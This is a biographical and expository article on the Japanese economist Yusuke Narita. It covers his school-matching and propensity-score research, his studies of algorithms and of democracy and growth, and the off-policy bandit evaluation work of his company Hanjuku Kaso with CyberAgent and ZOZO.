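# Yusuke Narita: economist, founder of Hanjuku Kaso and Japanese public commentator

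## Education in Tokyo and at MIT, and the post at Yale

Yusuke Narita (成田悠輔) is a Japanese economist who studies how governments and companies can use data and algorithms to make decisions, such as which child gets a place at which school. He studied at the University of Tokyo and received his doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2016. He then became an assistant professor at Yale University. He also founded Hanjuku Kaso (半熟仮想), a data company in Japan. His wider fame comes from his books and broadcasts, and from a dispute over his remarks about the elderly. The World Economic Forum, in its profile *Yusuke Narita*, counts him among the most widely known academics in Japan.

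Narita described his school years in *Interview with Visiting Faculty*, an undated conversation from about 2021 with the Center for Economic Institutions (CEI) at Hitotsubashi University in Tokyo. He was in his early teens in the late 1990s, when the web was opening up, and he began reading academic papers in English there, though he found them difficult. His interviewer had read that he had been in touch with the philosopher Kojin Karatani's circle since junior high school. Narita said this was more or less true. He credited the internet, which let a teenager find and contact distant groups, and named no mentor, then or later.

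In the same interview he played down his success as a student, saying he happened to be good at "playing the elite evaluation games". A Japanese applicant with a high enough exam score gets into a top university whatever else he does. American universities look at the whole person, and Narita thinks this pushes teenagers to polish every side of themselves, so that a system meant to reward diversity produces less of it. He offered no data for the comparison, but he has also studied, as an economist, how admission rules affect the people who go through them.

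Narita earned bachelor's and master's degrees in economics at the University of Tokyo. According to his Academyhills speaker profile, *成田悠輔(なりた・ゆうすけ)*, he won the university's Ouchi Hyoe prize (大内兵衛賞) for the best undergraduate thesis. The World Economic Forum describes the prize as going to an outstanding thesis only once every few years. Narita was publishing before he had a doctorate. His page in the economics research index RePEc, *Yusuke Narita*, lists papers from 2012 with the economists John William Hatfield and Fuhito Kojima on market design, which also became the subject of his doctorate.

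### Market design and the MIT thesis

Market design is the branch of economics that designs rules for allocating things such as school places, often without prices. Some public schools have more applicants than seats, and cities do not auction the seats, so they need another way to allocate them. Many cities use centralized school assignment, in which families rank schools and an algorithm assigns places. The algorithm uses the families' rankings, the priority each child has at each school (for having a sibling there or living nearby, for example), and a tie-breaker, often a lottery number, for children with equal priority.

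Most of these cities use a version of deferred acceptance, an algorithm that dates back to work by David Gale and Lloyd Shapley in 1962. Each child first applies to the school at the top of her list. Each school ranks its applicants by priority and then by lottery number, provisionally admits as many as it has seats for, and rejects the rest. The rejected children apply to the next school on their lists, which ranks them together with the children it has provisionally admitted and may now reject some of those. This repeats until no child has a new application to make. Under these rules, a family does best by listing schools in its true order of preference, so parents gain no advantage from knowing how to list schools strategically.

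Narita's adviser at MIT was Parag Pathak, who had written about how New York and Boston match students to schools and who won the American Economic Association's John Bates Clark Medal in 2018. Pathak lists Narita among the students he advised in his February 2025 curriculum vitae, hosted by the MIT Department of Economics.

In *Approaches to education market design*, Narita (2016) examined the assumption, built into most school-matching systems, that families know what they want when they submit their lists. Using data from New York City's high school match, he found that families' choices changed after the initial match as they learned more about the schools. He then built a model of demand in which families learn, face switching costs, and respond to the school they already have. He estimated that underlying preferences changed even more than the visible choices did, which undermined the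 benefit families got from the initial match. He also found rules that handled these changes better than New York's discretionary reapplication process. The size of the improvement depended heavily on inertia, the extent to which switching costs keep families where they are, so how well a match works depends on more than the quality of its algorithm.

His second chapter moved from families' satisfaction to how schools affect children's learning. Researchers often use admission lotteries to measure a school's effect on test scores, reasoning that only chance separates winners from losers. Narita examined in theory whether one popular research design extracts a random comparison from a centralized match, and derived a condition under which it does. He later published an article on this subject, *A Theory of Quasi-Experimental Evaluation of School Quality*, in *Management Science* (2021).

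He wrote the third chapter with Pathak, Atila Abdulkadiroğlu of Duke University and Joshua Angrist of MIT. It addresses the complementary problem of how to make full use of the lotteries. The chapter circulated as a working paper in 2015 and appeared in *Econometrica* in September 2017.

### How a school lottery becomes an experiment

If pupils at one kind of school score higher than pupils elsewhere, the schools may teach better, or the families who choose them may differ in ways that would have raised their children's scores anywhere. Causal inference is the set of methods for distinguishing what an action changed from what merely accompanied it. The cleanest method is an experiment that assigns the treatment at random. A school district that breaks ties between applicants by lottery runs such an experiment without intending to.

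But chance only partly determines the match. *Research Design Meets Market Design* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Angrist and colleagues, 2017) starts from the property, shared by deferred acceptance with lotteries and several other algorithms, that two applicants with the same list and the same priorities at every school have the same chance of a place at each one. Among such applicants, only the lottery number determines who gets an offer, so a researcher can compare them as if in a randomized trial. In practice, lists and priorities come in so many combinations that a real city has nearly as many types of applicant as applicants, which leaves almost nobody to compare.

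The propensity score solves this problem. It is the probability that a person or institution with given characteristics receives a treatment, here an offer of a school place. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proved in 1983 that researchers can match people on this probability alone instead of on every characteristic that affects it.

Suppose a school has 50 places. Twenty applicants have priority and are certain to get in. Another 60 draw lots for the remaining 30 places, so each has a score of 30/60, or 0.5. The researcher can't use the 20 priority applicants to measure the school's effect, because the school turned away no comparable child. The researcher compares only the 30 lottery winners with the 30 losers, because luck alone decided which of them got in.

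Applicants with quite different lists can share a score. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues gave an example with three schools of one seat each and five applicants, each with a different combination of list and priorities. One applicant is sure of a seat at the third school. The other four, including one who had hoped for the third school, all end up competing for the first on equal terms, and each has a 0.25 chance of a seat there. Applicants cannot be compared within types, because every type has only one member, but all four can be compared by score.

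In a citywide match, a child's chance of getting into one school also depends on her luck at every school she ranked higher. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues estimated these chances by simulation. For each year of their data, they drew new lottery numbers and reran the match a million times, counting how often each type of applicant was assigned to each school. They also derived a formula for the chances, which, unlike the simulation, shows where the randomness comes from.

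Let lottery numbers run from 0 to 1, with low numbers winning. Write *t* for the cutoff at the school in question, the highest lottery number that still wins a seat there. Write *m* for the most generous cutoff a child faces among the schools she ranked higher, with *m* = 0 if she has no chance at any of them and *m* = 1 if she is sure of a place at one. Then her probability of a place at this school is:

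- 0, if her priority is too low for the school;
- 1 − *m*, if her priority guarantees her a seat whenever she fails to get one she likes better;
- *t* − *m*, or 0 if *m* is larger than *t*, if she is in the group that must draw lots.

If *t* is 0.5 and *m* is 0.2, a child in the lottery group has a 0.3 chance of getting a place, because her number must fall between the two. A child with guaranteed priority has a 0.8 chance, because her number only has to be above 0.2.

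The second case means that even a school with empty seats can yield an experiment, because children arrive there at random after losing lotteries elsewhere. At one Denver middle school, STRIVE Prep's GVR campus, the district made only 112 offers for 147 seats. A researcher looking for oversubscribed schools would have skipped it, yet 116 of its applicants had a chance of an offer strictly between 0 and 1, all because of lotteries at schools they had ranked higher.

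The formula is exact only in an infinitely large market. In Denver's data, scores from the formula closely tracked those from the million simulated lotteries, and the estimated effects of the schools hardly changed with the method.

### What the Denver data showed

Denver suited the method because its public school district ran one match for most of its schools, including most of its charter schools, which receive public money but operate much more independently than ordinary public schools. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues used applications for grades 4 to 10 from two years of the match. Of 22,311 applicants, 10,203 ranked at least one charter school, and 3,466 of those had a lottery chance of a charter place that was greater than 0 and less than 1. The estimates use only some of these 3,466 applicants, since others lacked later test scores or had no usable comparison.

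Before any adjustment, more than 90 percent of children with a charter offer had ranked a charter first, compared with about 28 percent of those without an offer. When the economists compared only children with the same score, this gap nearly disappeared, as did the gaps in ethnicity, family income and earlier test results. Using the score let them keep around 2,400 pupils for this check, while comparing only children with identical lists and priorities would have left 464.

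Among children with a real lottery chance, about 75 percent of those offered a charter school seat enrolled in a charter school, as did about 31 percent of those without an offer. Because an offer did not fully determine attendance, the economists used it as an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts a supposed cause but affects the outcome only through that cause. The offer raised enrollment by 44 percentage points, so they divided its effect on test scores by 0.44 to get the effect of attending. A math gain of roughly 0.18 standard deviations from the offer becomes a gain of about 0.42 from attending.

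The table gives effects in standard deviations of test scores, with standard errors in brackets. The first column of estimates compares charter schools with the mix of schools the children would otherwise have attended. The other columns come from a joint model that separates charters run by three management networks (DSST, STRIVE and KIPP) from independent charters and from Denver's "innovation schools", which are district schools exempt from some union rules.

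| Subject | All charters | Network charters | Other charters | Innovation schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.42 (0.05) | 0.47 (0.06) | 0.06 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.10) |
| Reading | 0.17 (0.05) | 0.15 (0.07) | −0.26 (0.19) | −0.04 (0.12) |
| Writing | 0.30 (0.06) | 0.35 (0.07) | 0.09 (0.18) | 0.15 (0.12) |

The math effect is large for a school reform and similar to those in earlier lottery studies in Boston. It comes entirely from the networks. For other charters and for innovation schools, no estimate differs reliably from zero, though the figures for the other charters are too imprecise to rule out much. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues also showed that without the propensity score, the same calculation gives a math effect of only 0.23, about half the size.

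The gain over older lottery methods was mainly in precision. Earlier researchers had often looked only at whether a child won a place at her first-choice school, which ignores every lottery further down her list. In Denver in 2013, that approach would have missed 15 charter schools and needed a sample about 1.6 times as large to match the precision of the math estimate.

These figures describe only children who attend a charter if the match offers them a place and otherwise do not. They may not hold for children who would never apply, or for a large expansion of the sector. The economists warned that such estimates "need not predict the effects of policy changes", but they found Boston encouraging because new charter schools there had produced gains similar to those estimated from earlier lotteries.

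The method also needs a lottery. Some English towns break ties by distance from the school, and selective schools use exam scores, so two children with the same list and priorities no longer have the same chance. In *Breaking Ties* (2021), which *Econometrica* published in January 2022, the same four economists defined a local version of the score that covers tie-breakers such as exam results as well as lotteries. By then other researchers had used the original score to evaluate management training and courses for entrepreneurs.

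### Yale and the visiting posts

Pathak's curriculum vitae lists Yale's economics department as Narita's first post after his 2016 doctorate. He was there by December 2016, when the IZA Institute of Labor Economics issued its version of *Research Design Meets Market Design* with Yale as his affiliation. The September 2017 *Econometrica* article also lists the Cowles Foundation, Yale's center for economic theory and econometrics, as an affiliation.

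He has held visiting posts alongside his post at Yale. He spent four months at Hitotsubashi as a specially appointed associate professor. CEI interviewed him as he was leaving, apparently in about 2021, since he mentions the pandemic and the ten years since the 2011 earthquake. By March 2021 he was a visiting fellow of the Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI), a policy institute attached to Japan's economy ministry, and he held that fellowship until March 31, 2024. The World Economic Forum also lists a past visiting assistant professorship at Stanford University, without a date.

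RIETI's *NARITA Yusuke* lists him as an assistant professor at Yale as of March 31, 2024, in the economics department, the Cowles Foundation and Y-RISE, a Yale research initiative. This is the latest firmly dated evidence of his affiliation. An undated speaker biography from Gartner, a research and advisory company, mentions his later book on capitalism and still describes him as holding the Yale post. Some other recent profiles omit Yale, but an omission from a speaker biography is not evidence that he has left.

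## Research on algorithms, experiments and democracy

At Yale, Narita extended the idea behind his school-lottery work to algorithms in general. A school match allocates places using only the information that families and schools submit. Many other algorithms work the same way, such as a bank's credit score, a court's software for predicting a defendant's behavior, or a government's formula for deciding who qualifies for aid. In *Algorithm is Experiment* (2021), Narita and Kohei Yata, who was also at Yale, argued that a researcher who knows such a rule exactly can treat its decisions as a natural experiment and measure the effects of the loan, jail term or aid. They later renamed the paper *Algorithm as Experiment*.

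### Comparing cases on either side of a boundary

Many of these rules involve no lottery. Suppose a government gives grants to hospitals that provide at least $25,000 of unpaid care per bed. A hospital with $25,100 gets the money and one with $24,900 does not, although the two hardly differ. Economists have long compared such cases using regression discontinuity design. This is simple with one cutoff but much harder when an algorithm combines dozens of characteristics, because the researcher may not be able to tell where the boundary between approval and rejection lies.

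Narita and Yata solved this with a new version of the propensity score. Write *x* for the characteristics of a case and *A*(*x*) for the probability that the algorithm chooses the treatment for it. Under a fixed rule, *A*(*x*) is always 0 or 1. Now draw a ball of radius δ around *x*, average *A* over every point in the ball, and let the ball shrink:

*p*(*x*) = the limit, as δ → 0, of the average of *A* over all points within distance δ of *x*

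With a single characteristic, the ball is an interval. For a hospital with $40,000 of unpaid care per bed, every point in a narrow enough interval qualifies for the grant, so the score is 1. For a hospital with $10,000, no point qualifies and the score is 0. At exactly $25,000, half the interval qualifies however narrow it gets, so the score is 1/2. If a rule has two cutoffs and a case is at the corner where they meet, a quarter of the ball qualifies and the score is 1/4.

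Narita and Yata proved that researchers can learn the effect of the algorithm's choice from the data where this score is strictly between 0 and 1, but not elsewhere. The proof assumes that average outcomes would change smoothly across the boundary if the treatment stayed the same. Almost any algorithm therefore allows some comparison, unless it treats everyone or no one.

Hardly any hospitals sit exactly on a boundary, so in practice the researcher uses a small ball with a radius greater than zero. With a radius of $5,000, a hospital at $27,000 has an interval from $22,000 to $32,000. Seven tenths of that interval qualifies, so the hospital's score is 0.7. When there are many characteristics, a computer draws random points in the ball, runs the rule at each one and counts the share that qualifies. The researcher doesn't have to locate the boundary but must be able to run the algorithm, so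 the method can't be used on algorithms that companies or agencies keep secret.

To test the method, Narita and Yata simulated 1,000 samples of 10,000 people with 100 characteristics each. A machine-learning rule decided the treatment for 99 percent of the people, and a coin flip decided it for the rest. At several ball sizes, adding people near the rule's boundary to the coin-flip group made the estimates more accurate. Larger balls reduced random error by including more people, but increased bias because those people were less alike.

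*Breaking Ties*, the follow-up to the school-lottery study, uses similar reasoning. Narita and his co-authors treat an applicant close to a school's test cutoff as having a 50% chance there, and combine such chances with the lottery chances at other schools on her list to get her probability of each offer.

### Relief money for American hospitals

Narita and Yata applied their method to US hospital funding during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Coronavirus Aid, Relief, and Economic Security (CARES) Act and a related program set aside $175 billion for health care providers. The study covers $10 billion of this, which the government reserved for "safety net" hospitals. An acute care hospital qualified if it met three conditions:

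- a score of at least 20.2 percent on a Medicare index of how much of its inpatient care goes to low-income patients;
- at least $25,000 of uncompensated care per bed each year;
- a profit margin of 3 percent or less.

The government then divided the money according to the index multiplied by the number of beds, with a minimum of $5 million per hospital and a maximum of $50 million. Most eligible hospitals got the minimum.

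In a simple comparison, each additional $1 million in grant money was associated with 5.58 more beds occupied by adults with confirmed or suspected Covid-19 in the week from July 31, 2020. The money may have helped hospitals take in more patients, but the rule selected hospitals that served poorer patients, and these might have had more Covid-19 patients anyway.

To separate the two, Narita and Yata used eligibility as an instrumental variable for funding. They kept only hospitals with a score strictly between 0 and 1 and estimated two equations:

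- funding = γ₀ + γ₁ × eligibility + γ₂ × score + error
- patients = β₀ + β₁ × funding predicted by the first equation + β₂ × score + error

The number of interest, β₁, is the change in patients for each additional $1 million. Including the score matters because a hospital with a score of 0.9 is deeper inside the eligible zone than one with a score of 0.1, and may differ from it in other ways. With a small enough ball, this adjustment removed most of the differences in finances and patient care between eligible and ineligible hospitals.

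Eligibility raised funding by about $14 million on average. With the score included, the apparent gain in patients disappeared. The estimates ranged from 1.03 to 4.08 fewer patients per $1 million, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. Without the score, the same two-step calculation would have given 3.25 more patients. Narita and Yata repeated the analysis for each week up to April 2, 2021 and still found no clear effect. Among the hospitals with the lowest revenue, the estimate rose during the winter surge, but not by enough to rule out chance. The May 2024 version of *Algorithm as Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2024) again reported little effect.

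Narita and Yata took the result as evidence for the concern that the money was poorly targeted, but the result supports it only weakly. Hospitals far inside the eligible zone, which include the neediest, have a score of 1 and drop out of the comparison. A count of Covid-19 patients also can't show whether a grant kept a struggling hospital open, which was one of the program's aims. The patient data begin on July 31, after the first wave, and Narita and Yata calculated the grants from hospitals' 2018 cost reports instead of observing the payments.

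### Giving participants a say in an experiment

Unlike in the hospital study, researchers running a randomized trial write the assignment rule themselves, and they usually give every participant the same chance of treatment. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* sets out the main ethical objection, which is that randomization treats equal people unequally, and that it is hard to justify giving money to only one of two equally poor households. In trials in Kenya and South Africa, some people in the control groups thought the division was unfair.

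Narita proposed a different experimental design, which he calls Experiment-as-Market, in *Incorporating ethics and welfare into randomized experiments*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2021. RePEc lists a 2018 version titled *Toward an Ethical Experiment* and a later one titled *Experiment-as-Market*.

The researcher starts with how much each participant wants each treatment and how much she is likely to benefit from it, as predicted from earlier data. Every participant then gets the same budget of artificial money to spend on chances of receiving the treatments. A treatment costs less for people who are likely to benefit more from it. A computer adjusts the prices until the chances people want to buy match the places available, then assigns treatments at random using those chances, none of which is exactly 0 or 1.

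Two people who want a treatment equally can therefore have different chances of getting it if one stands to gain more from it. The researcher knows each person's chances, so she can adjust for them, as in the school lotteries, and recover the same average effects as an ordinary trial. Narita also showed that participants in a large trial can gain almost nothing by misstating their preferences.

He tested the design on data from a trial in rural Kenya, in which Michael Kremer and colleagues had protected springs from contamination and measured the effect on children's diarrhea. Narita estimated how much households valued the cleaner water and how much their children would benefit, then simulated the trial under his design and under ordinary randomization. His design gave participants higher predicted well-being, and the two designs produced estimates of the treatment's effect that were similar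 in size and precision.

The test was a simulation, so it does not show how villagers would respond to an artificial market. The gain in well-being also depends on predicting who will benefit, and researchers often run a trial because they cannot yet predict this well. The design also does not fully resolve the complaint about equal treatment, because two households with the same needs and preferences get the same chances but may still get different results in the draw.

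### Democracy and economic growth

Neither a lottery nor a published formula determines which countries become democracies, so Narita used historical instrumental variables to study democracy's effects. RePEc lists a first paper with Ayumi Sudo, from 2021, that covered only 2020. They soon extended the analysis to 2001–2020. In *Curse of Democracy* (2021), they reported that democracy had slowed growth in gross domestic product (GDP) over that period, through lower investment and trade, and had caused more deaths from Covid-19 in 2020. Narita later drew on the study in a popular book. In *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (2025), he revised the work as sole author and added data up to 2022. The estimates below come from that revision.

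His main measure of democracy is an index from the Varieties of Democracy project, which combines freedom of association and expression, clean elections and the right to vote. One standard deviation on this index is roughly the gap between Mozambique and Mexico, or between Mexico and Denmark. The United States and China are three standard deviations apart. Three other democracy indices gave similar results.

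The five instruments all come from earlier studies of why some countries are rich. The best known is the death rate among European settlers in the colonies. Where disease killed many settlers, Europeans tended to set up governments designed to extract resources rather than settle. Where more survived, they built institutions that protected individual liberties, and the difference persists today. The other instruments are population density in the 1500s, whether a country has a British legal system, the share of people who speak English or another Western European language, and the crops and minerals a country produces.

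The table shows the estimated effect of one standard deviation more democracy on annual growth, in percentage points. Standard errors are in brackets, and the estimates include no further controls.

| Instrument | Countries | GDP, 2001–2019 | GDP, 2020–2022 | Night-time light, 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settler mortality | 81 | −2.5 (0.3) | −0.9 (0.1) | −2.8 (0.7) |
| Population density in the 1500s | 86 | −2.2 (0.4) | −0.9 (0.1) | −1.8 (0.4) |
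| British legal origin | 90 | −1.8 (0.5) | −0.8 (0.2) | −2.5 (0.6) |
| Language | 132 | −1.0 (0.9) | −0.7 (0.3) | −1.6 (1.1) |
| Crops and minerals | 138 | −2.2 (0.5) | −1.0 (0.2) | −2.3 (0.5) |

The median estimate for 2001–2019 is a loss of 2.2 percentage points a year, which is very large compared with average growth of 3.8 percent. All the estimates are negative, but only those based on historical population density and on crops and minerals remained statistically significant for 2001–2019 when Narita controlled for climate, latitude, population density and median age.

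For the pandemic, he estimated that one standard deviation more democracy led to 22.4 more excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) per 100,000 people from 2020 to 2022, with a standard error of about 8. He attributed the difference mainly to democracies' weaker and narrower restrictions at the start of the outbreak, although democracies did not act more slowly.

"We do not argue that democracy is undesirable overall," Narita wrote, citing its value apart from economic results. He also estimated that democracy slowed the growth of carbon emissions per person.

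### Can the figures and the instruments be trusted?

Autocratic governments may exaggerate their growth, so Narita uses satellite measurements of light at night, which a government can't easily falsify. The last column of the table shows that democracies did worse on this measure too, so false GDP figures alone probably don't explain the result. But the light data end in 2013, and light can grow very quickly in a poor country that is just getting electricity. It grew by an average of 48 percent a year in Cambodia and 0.8 percent in the United Kingdom.

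Covid-19 death counts have the same problem, since a government can fail to test for the disease or report deaths from it. Excess deaths are harder to hide, but Narita and Sudo found their 2021 estimates for excess deaths too imprecise to be conclusive. The 2025 estimate is more precise. It uses figures from *The Economist*, which relies on a statistical model for countries that do not publish complete death counts.

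The instruments are a more serious weakness. Settler mortality, for example, is a valid instrument only if deaths centuries ago affect growth today only through democracy. Narita acknowledged that his instruments "are not ideal" but argued that their flaws should bias the results in different directions. A disease-ridden climate may directly slow growth, which would make democracy look better than it is, while a large historical population may directly help growth, which would make democracy look worse. He reasoned that if the instruments still produce similar results, their separate flaws are unlikely to explain them.

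That defense fails if all five instruments share a flaw. Shiota (2022) proposed one in *Does democracy cause slower economic growth in the 21st century*, a post on his personal blog. The instruments also predict higher income per person, and rich countries tend to grow more slowly because they have fewer easy gains left. Narita himself cites research showing that poor countries have tended to catch up with rich ones since about 2000. That change could make countries with a democratic inheritance appear to grow more slowly in this century but not in the last, even if democracy had no effect.

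Narita controlled for initial GDP and found little change, but Shiota argued that this control creates a new problem. Among countries with the same income, those without the historical advantages must have become rich some other way, often through oil. The analysis then compares democracies with resource-rich autocracies, which do well when resource prices are high. Prices were lower in the 1980s and 1990s than in the 2000s and 2010s, which would also fit the reversal that Narita found. Shiota did not test this argument with data, but it remains plausible because Narita's listed controls do not include oil wealth.

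Narita also used two statistical methods that allow some of the instruments to be invalid. Their seven estimates for growth in 2001–2019 were all negative, but only two were statistically significant. The methods need enough of the instruments to be valid, so they offer little protection against a flaw that all the instruments share.

### What later years and other studies add

The 2021 study covered only two decades, which included China's boom and a global financial crisis. Narita found negative effects before, during and after the crisis, and when he left out both China and the United States. The effect continued in 2020–2022, though the pandemic makes those years unusual. Using the same instruments, he found no significant negative effect for 1981–2000. This fits his view that something changed around the turn of the century, but it also fits Shiota's explanation.

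*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, is the best-known opposing result. It found that countries grew faster after becoming democratic between 1960 and 2010. Acemoglu and colleagues asked a different question from Narita, who compares more democratic countries with less democratic ones. They compare each country with itself before and after a change, which removes the effect of lasting differences such as geography and colonial history.

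Narita extended their analysis to 2020. From 1960 to 2020, becoming a democracy raised income per person by about 29 percent in the long run. For 2001–2020, the estimated effect was negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and Narita called the evidence inconclusive. His case that democracy itself slows growth in this century therefore depends on comparisons between countries, where the doubts about the instruments matter most.

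## Hanjuku Kaso and the evaluation of decision algorithms

Narita's company, Hanjuku Kaso (半熟仮想), works on the algorithms that businesses and public bodies use to make choices, such as which product to recommend. "Hanjuku" means half-cooked, as in a soft-boiled egg, and "kaso" means virtual or hypothetical. The company was operating by 2020, when MIT Technology Review named Narita one of its Innovators Under 35 in Japan and described him as the company's president.

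Narita is more accurately called a co-founder of Hanjuku Kaso than its founder, though the World Economic Forum calls him the founder and Academyhills uses both terms. Japan's Cabinet Office, in its summary of a government prize that the company shared, names two other co-founders: Shunsuke Aihara, who led the company's technology, and Yuta Saito, who led its science. Saito was still an undergraduate at the Tokyo Institute of Technology in early 2021. He later began a doctorate at Cornell University, and he co-wrote three of the four studies described below.

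In 2020 Narita ran the company in Japan by day and did his Yale research at night, when it was daytime in Connecticut. His profiles describe joint research and projects with dozens of companies, municipalities and non-profit organizations. He told MIT Technology Review that his ultimate goal was to make public policies "mechanical and intelligent".

### Who the partners are

Academyhills lists six partners in joint research or business: the advertising company CyberAgent, the fashion retailer ZOZO, the education company Gakken, the food brand Kayanoya, and the cities of New York and Chicago.

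The ZOZO partnership is the best documented. ZOZO staff co-wrote a paper with Narita, and the Cabinet Office describes a joint project of ZOZO, Hanjuku Kaso, Yale and the Tokyo Institute of Technology. Aihara, of Hanjuku Kaso, was also advising ZOZO's research arm. A joint paper confirms the work with CyberAgent, but Narita signed it as a Yale economist, so it is evidence of a research collaboration and not of a contract with his company.

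Narita's biography lists Gakken and Kayanoya but does not describe the work. MIT Technology Review names the education departments of New York and Chicago as partners, also without details. The New York connection may be academic, since Narita had used the city's school data in his thesis. The Academyhills list omits Sony, although Sony staff co-wrote two papers with Narita in 2025. Saito includes Sony in his own list of partners, along with CyberAgent, ZOZO and SMN.

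### Estimating how a new rule would perform

Many websites choose what to show with a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options, learns from the results, and balances trying options against using the best one so far. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because a gambler facing several machines must also decide when to stop trying them all and settle on one.

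A company that wants to replace its algorithm can run the old and new versions side by side, but this takes time and money, and the new version may do badly. Off-policy evaluation instead uses records made under the old algorithm to estimate how the new one would perform. This is difficult because each record shows only what happened with the option the old algorithm chose, and the options it favored appear more often.

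The basic solution is to reweight the records:

estimated result = the average, over all records, of (new probability ÷ old probability) × outcome

Suppose an old rule showed advert A 800 times and got 16 clicks, and showed advert B 200 times and got 8 clicks. A new rule would show A 20 percent of the time and B 80 percent. The old rule showed A four times as often as the new one would, so each click on A counts as 20/80, or 0.25, and each click on B counts as 80/20, or 4. The new rule's estimated click rate is (16 × 0.25 + 8 × 4) / 1,000 = 3.6 percent, compared with 2.4 percent under the old rule.

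If the old rule had never shown B, the calculation would fail because there would be no clicks to reweight. It also becomes unreliable if the old rule showed B very rarely. With an old probability of 1 percent and a new one of 80 percent, each click on B would count 80 times, so a single click in 1,000 records would raise the estimate by 8 percentage points. The extreme case is a rule with no randomness, which *Algorithm as Experiment* handles by comparing cases near the rule's boundary.

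The direct method instead trains a model to predict the result of every option. It avoids the large weights, but its accuracy depends on the model's. The doubly robust method combines the two approaches. It starts from the model's prediction and uses reweighted records to correct the errors. Suppose a model predicts a click rate of 1.5 percent for A and 5 percent for B, which gives 4.3 percent for the new rule. For the recorded data, it predicts 12 clicks on A, 4 fewer than occurred, and 10 on B, 2 more than occurred. The correction is (4 × 0.25 − 2 × 4) / 1,000, or −0.7 percentage points, which brings the estimate back to 3.6 percent. In real data, a good model leaves only small errors for the weights to multiply, so the estimate varies less.

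### Choosing advert designs at CyberAgent

In *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback*, Narita, Yasui and Yata (2018) looked for the most precise way to do this reweighting. Shota Yasui worked at CyberAgent, and Yata also co-wrote *Algorithm as Experiment*. They presented the study at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2019.

Its main theoretical result is surprising because even a company that knows the exact probabilities its old rule used gets a more precise answer in large samples by estimating them from the records. Suppose the old rule had a 20 percent chance of showing B each time but happened to show it in 250 of 1,000 cases, with 10 clicks. Reweighting with the true 20 percent puts B's click rate at 5 percent. Using the actual share, 25 percent, corrects for B appearing more often than expected and gives 4 percent, which matches the 10 clicks in 250 showings.

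CyberAgent's bandit algorithm chose among four designs for each advert. It predicted each design's click rate for the user, drew a random number around each prediction and showed the design with the highest draw. Narita and colleagues used records from April 20–26, 2018 to find the best design for each kind of user, then used records from April 27–29 to estimate how well always showing that design would have performed. Using the same records for both steps would have overstated the performance of designs that had drawn more clicks by chance.

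The table shows the estimated click rates with 95 percent margins of error, based on 57,619 observations. CyberAgent kept its real click rates confidential, so the figures are multiplied by an undisclosed constant.

| How the probabilities were obtained | Existing rule | Best design for each user |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 1.036 ± 0.083 | 1.140 ± 0.171 |
| Estimated by gradient boosting | 1.047 ± 0.064 | 1.197 ± 0.131 |
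| Estimated by ridge logistic regression | 0.987 ± 0.058 | 1.108 ± 0.113 |
| Estimated by random forest | 1.036 ± 0.077 | 1.194 ± 0.159 |

Estimating the probabilities narrowed the margins of error by 6 to 34 percent, as the theory predicted. The evidence for a better advertising rule is weaker. Narita and colleagues reported a gain of 10 to 15 percent and called it statistically significant because the existing rule's estimated click rate fell below the new rule's range. With gradient boosting and ridge regression, the rate was only just below that range, and with random forest it was practically level with the bottom of the range. The comparison also ignores the margin of error in the existing rule's rate. The study did not put the new rule into use, so the gain remains a prediction.

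### Fashion recommendations at ZOZO

CyberAgent's data were private, so other researchers could not check the results or try rival methods on them. Researchers had mostly tested off-policy methods on private company data like this or on simulations, which may not resemble real users. To make such checks and comparisons possible, Saito, Matsutani and colleagues released both data and software in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2020). Narita also had a political reason for releasing such tools, which was to spread the power of data and algorithms beyond "monopolistic enterprises in the United States and China".

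The data come from ZOZOTOWN, Japan's largest online fashion store. For seven days in late November 2019, each time the site recommended items to a user, it picked one of two rules at random. One rule chose items at random. The other was Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm that keeps a range of plausible click rates for each item, draws a number from each range and shows the items with the highest draws. An item with few past views has a wide range, so it sometimes gets a high draw and is shown, which provides more data on its click rate.

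The experiment produced about 26 million records in three campaigns. The general campaign covered 80 items, the men's campaign 34 and the women's campaign 46. Each record includes the probability that the rule would show the item, which reweighting requires. In the general campaign, users clicked on 0.50 percent of Thompson sampling's recommendations and 0.35 percent of the random ones. The gaps in the men's and women's campaigns were similar in size.

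Earlier public datasets from Yahoo and the advertising company Criteo each contained records from only one rule. With records from two rules, a researcher can use one rule's records to estimate the other's click rate, then compare the estimate with the actual rate. Saito and colleagues did this for several methods, using records from Thompson sampling to estimate the click rate of the random rule. The table gives the typical error in percentage points. The true click rates were 0.35 percent for all items and 0.51 percent for men's items.

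| Method | All items, 10,000 records | All items, 300,000 records | Men's items, 10,000 records | Men's items, 300,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 0.190 | 0.049 | 0.368 | 0.079 |
| Direct method | 0.080 | 0.103 | 0.304 | 0.077 |
| Doubly robust | 0.120 | 0.048 | 0.375 | 0.061 |
| Doubly robust with reduced weights | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.373 | 0.046 |

With 300,000 records, the doubly robust method with reduced weights was the most accurate in all three campaigns. With 10,000 records, the direct method was the most accurate for men's and women's items, but its error for men's items was more than half the true click rate. A company using these methods in practice would not know the true rate, so it could not tell which method to trust. Saito and colleagues concluded that the field needed a reliable way to choose a method from the data.

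The calculations assume that the chance that a user clicks an item does not depend on the items shown next to it. This is doubtful for a page that shows three pieces of clothing side by side. Saito and colleagues also warned that researchers might develop methods that suit this one dataset and work less well elsewhere.

The ZOZO project won the Prime Minister's Award at the third Japan Open Innovation Prize. Saito collected the award in Tokyo on February 25, 2021, according to an April 2021 article in Tokyo Tech News, and shared it with Narita, Aihara and Megumi Matsutani of ZOZO's research arm. The Cabinet Office credited the project with raising clicks on recommendations by more than 40 percent over the previous algorithm and cutting development work by 30 percent. The click figure is close to the 43 percent gap between Thompson sampling and random choice in the general campaign. If it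 comes from that comparison, it measures the gain over random recommendations, which are easy to beat, and not over the previous algorithm.

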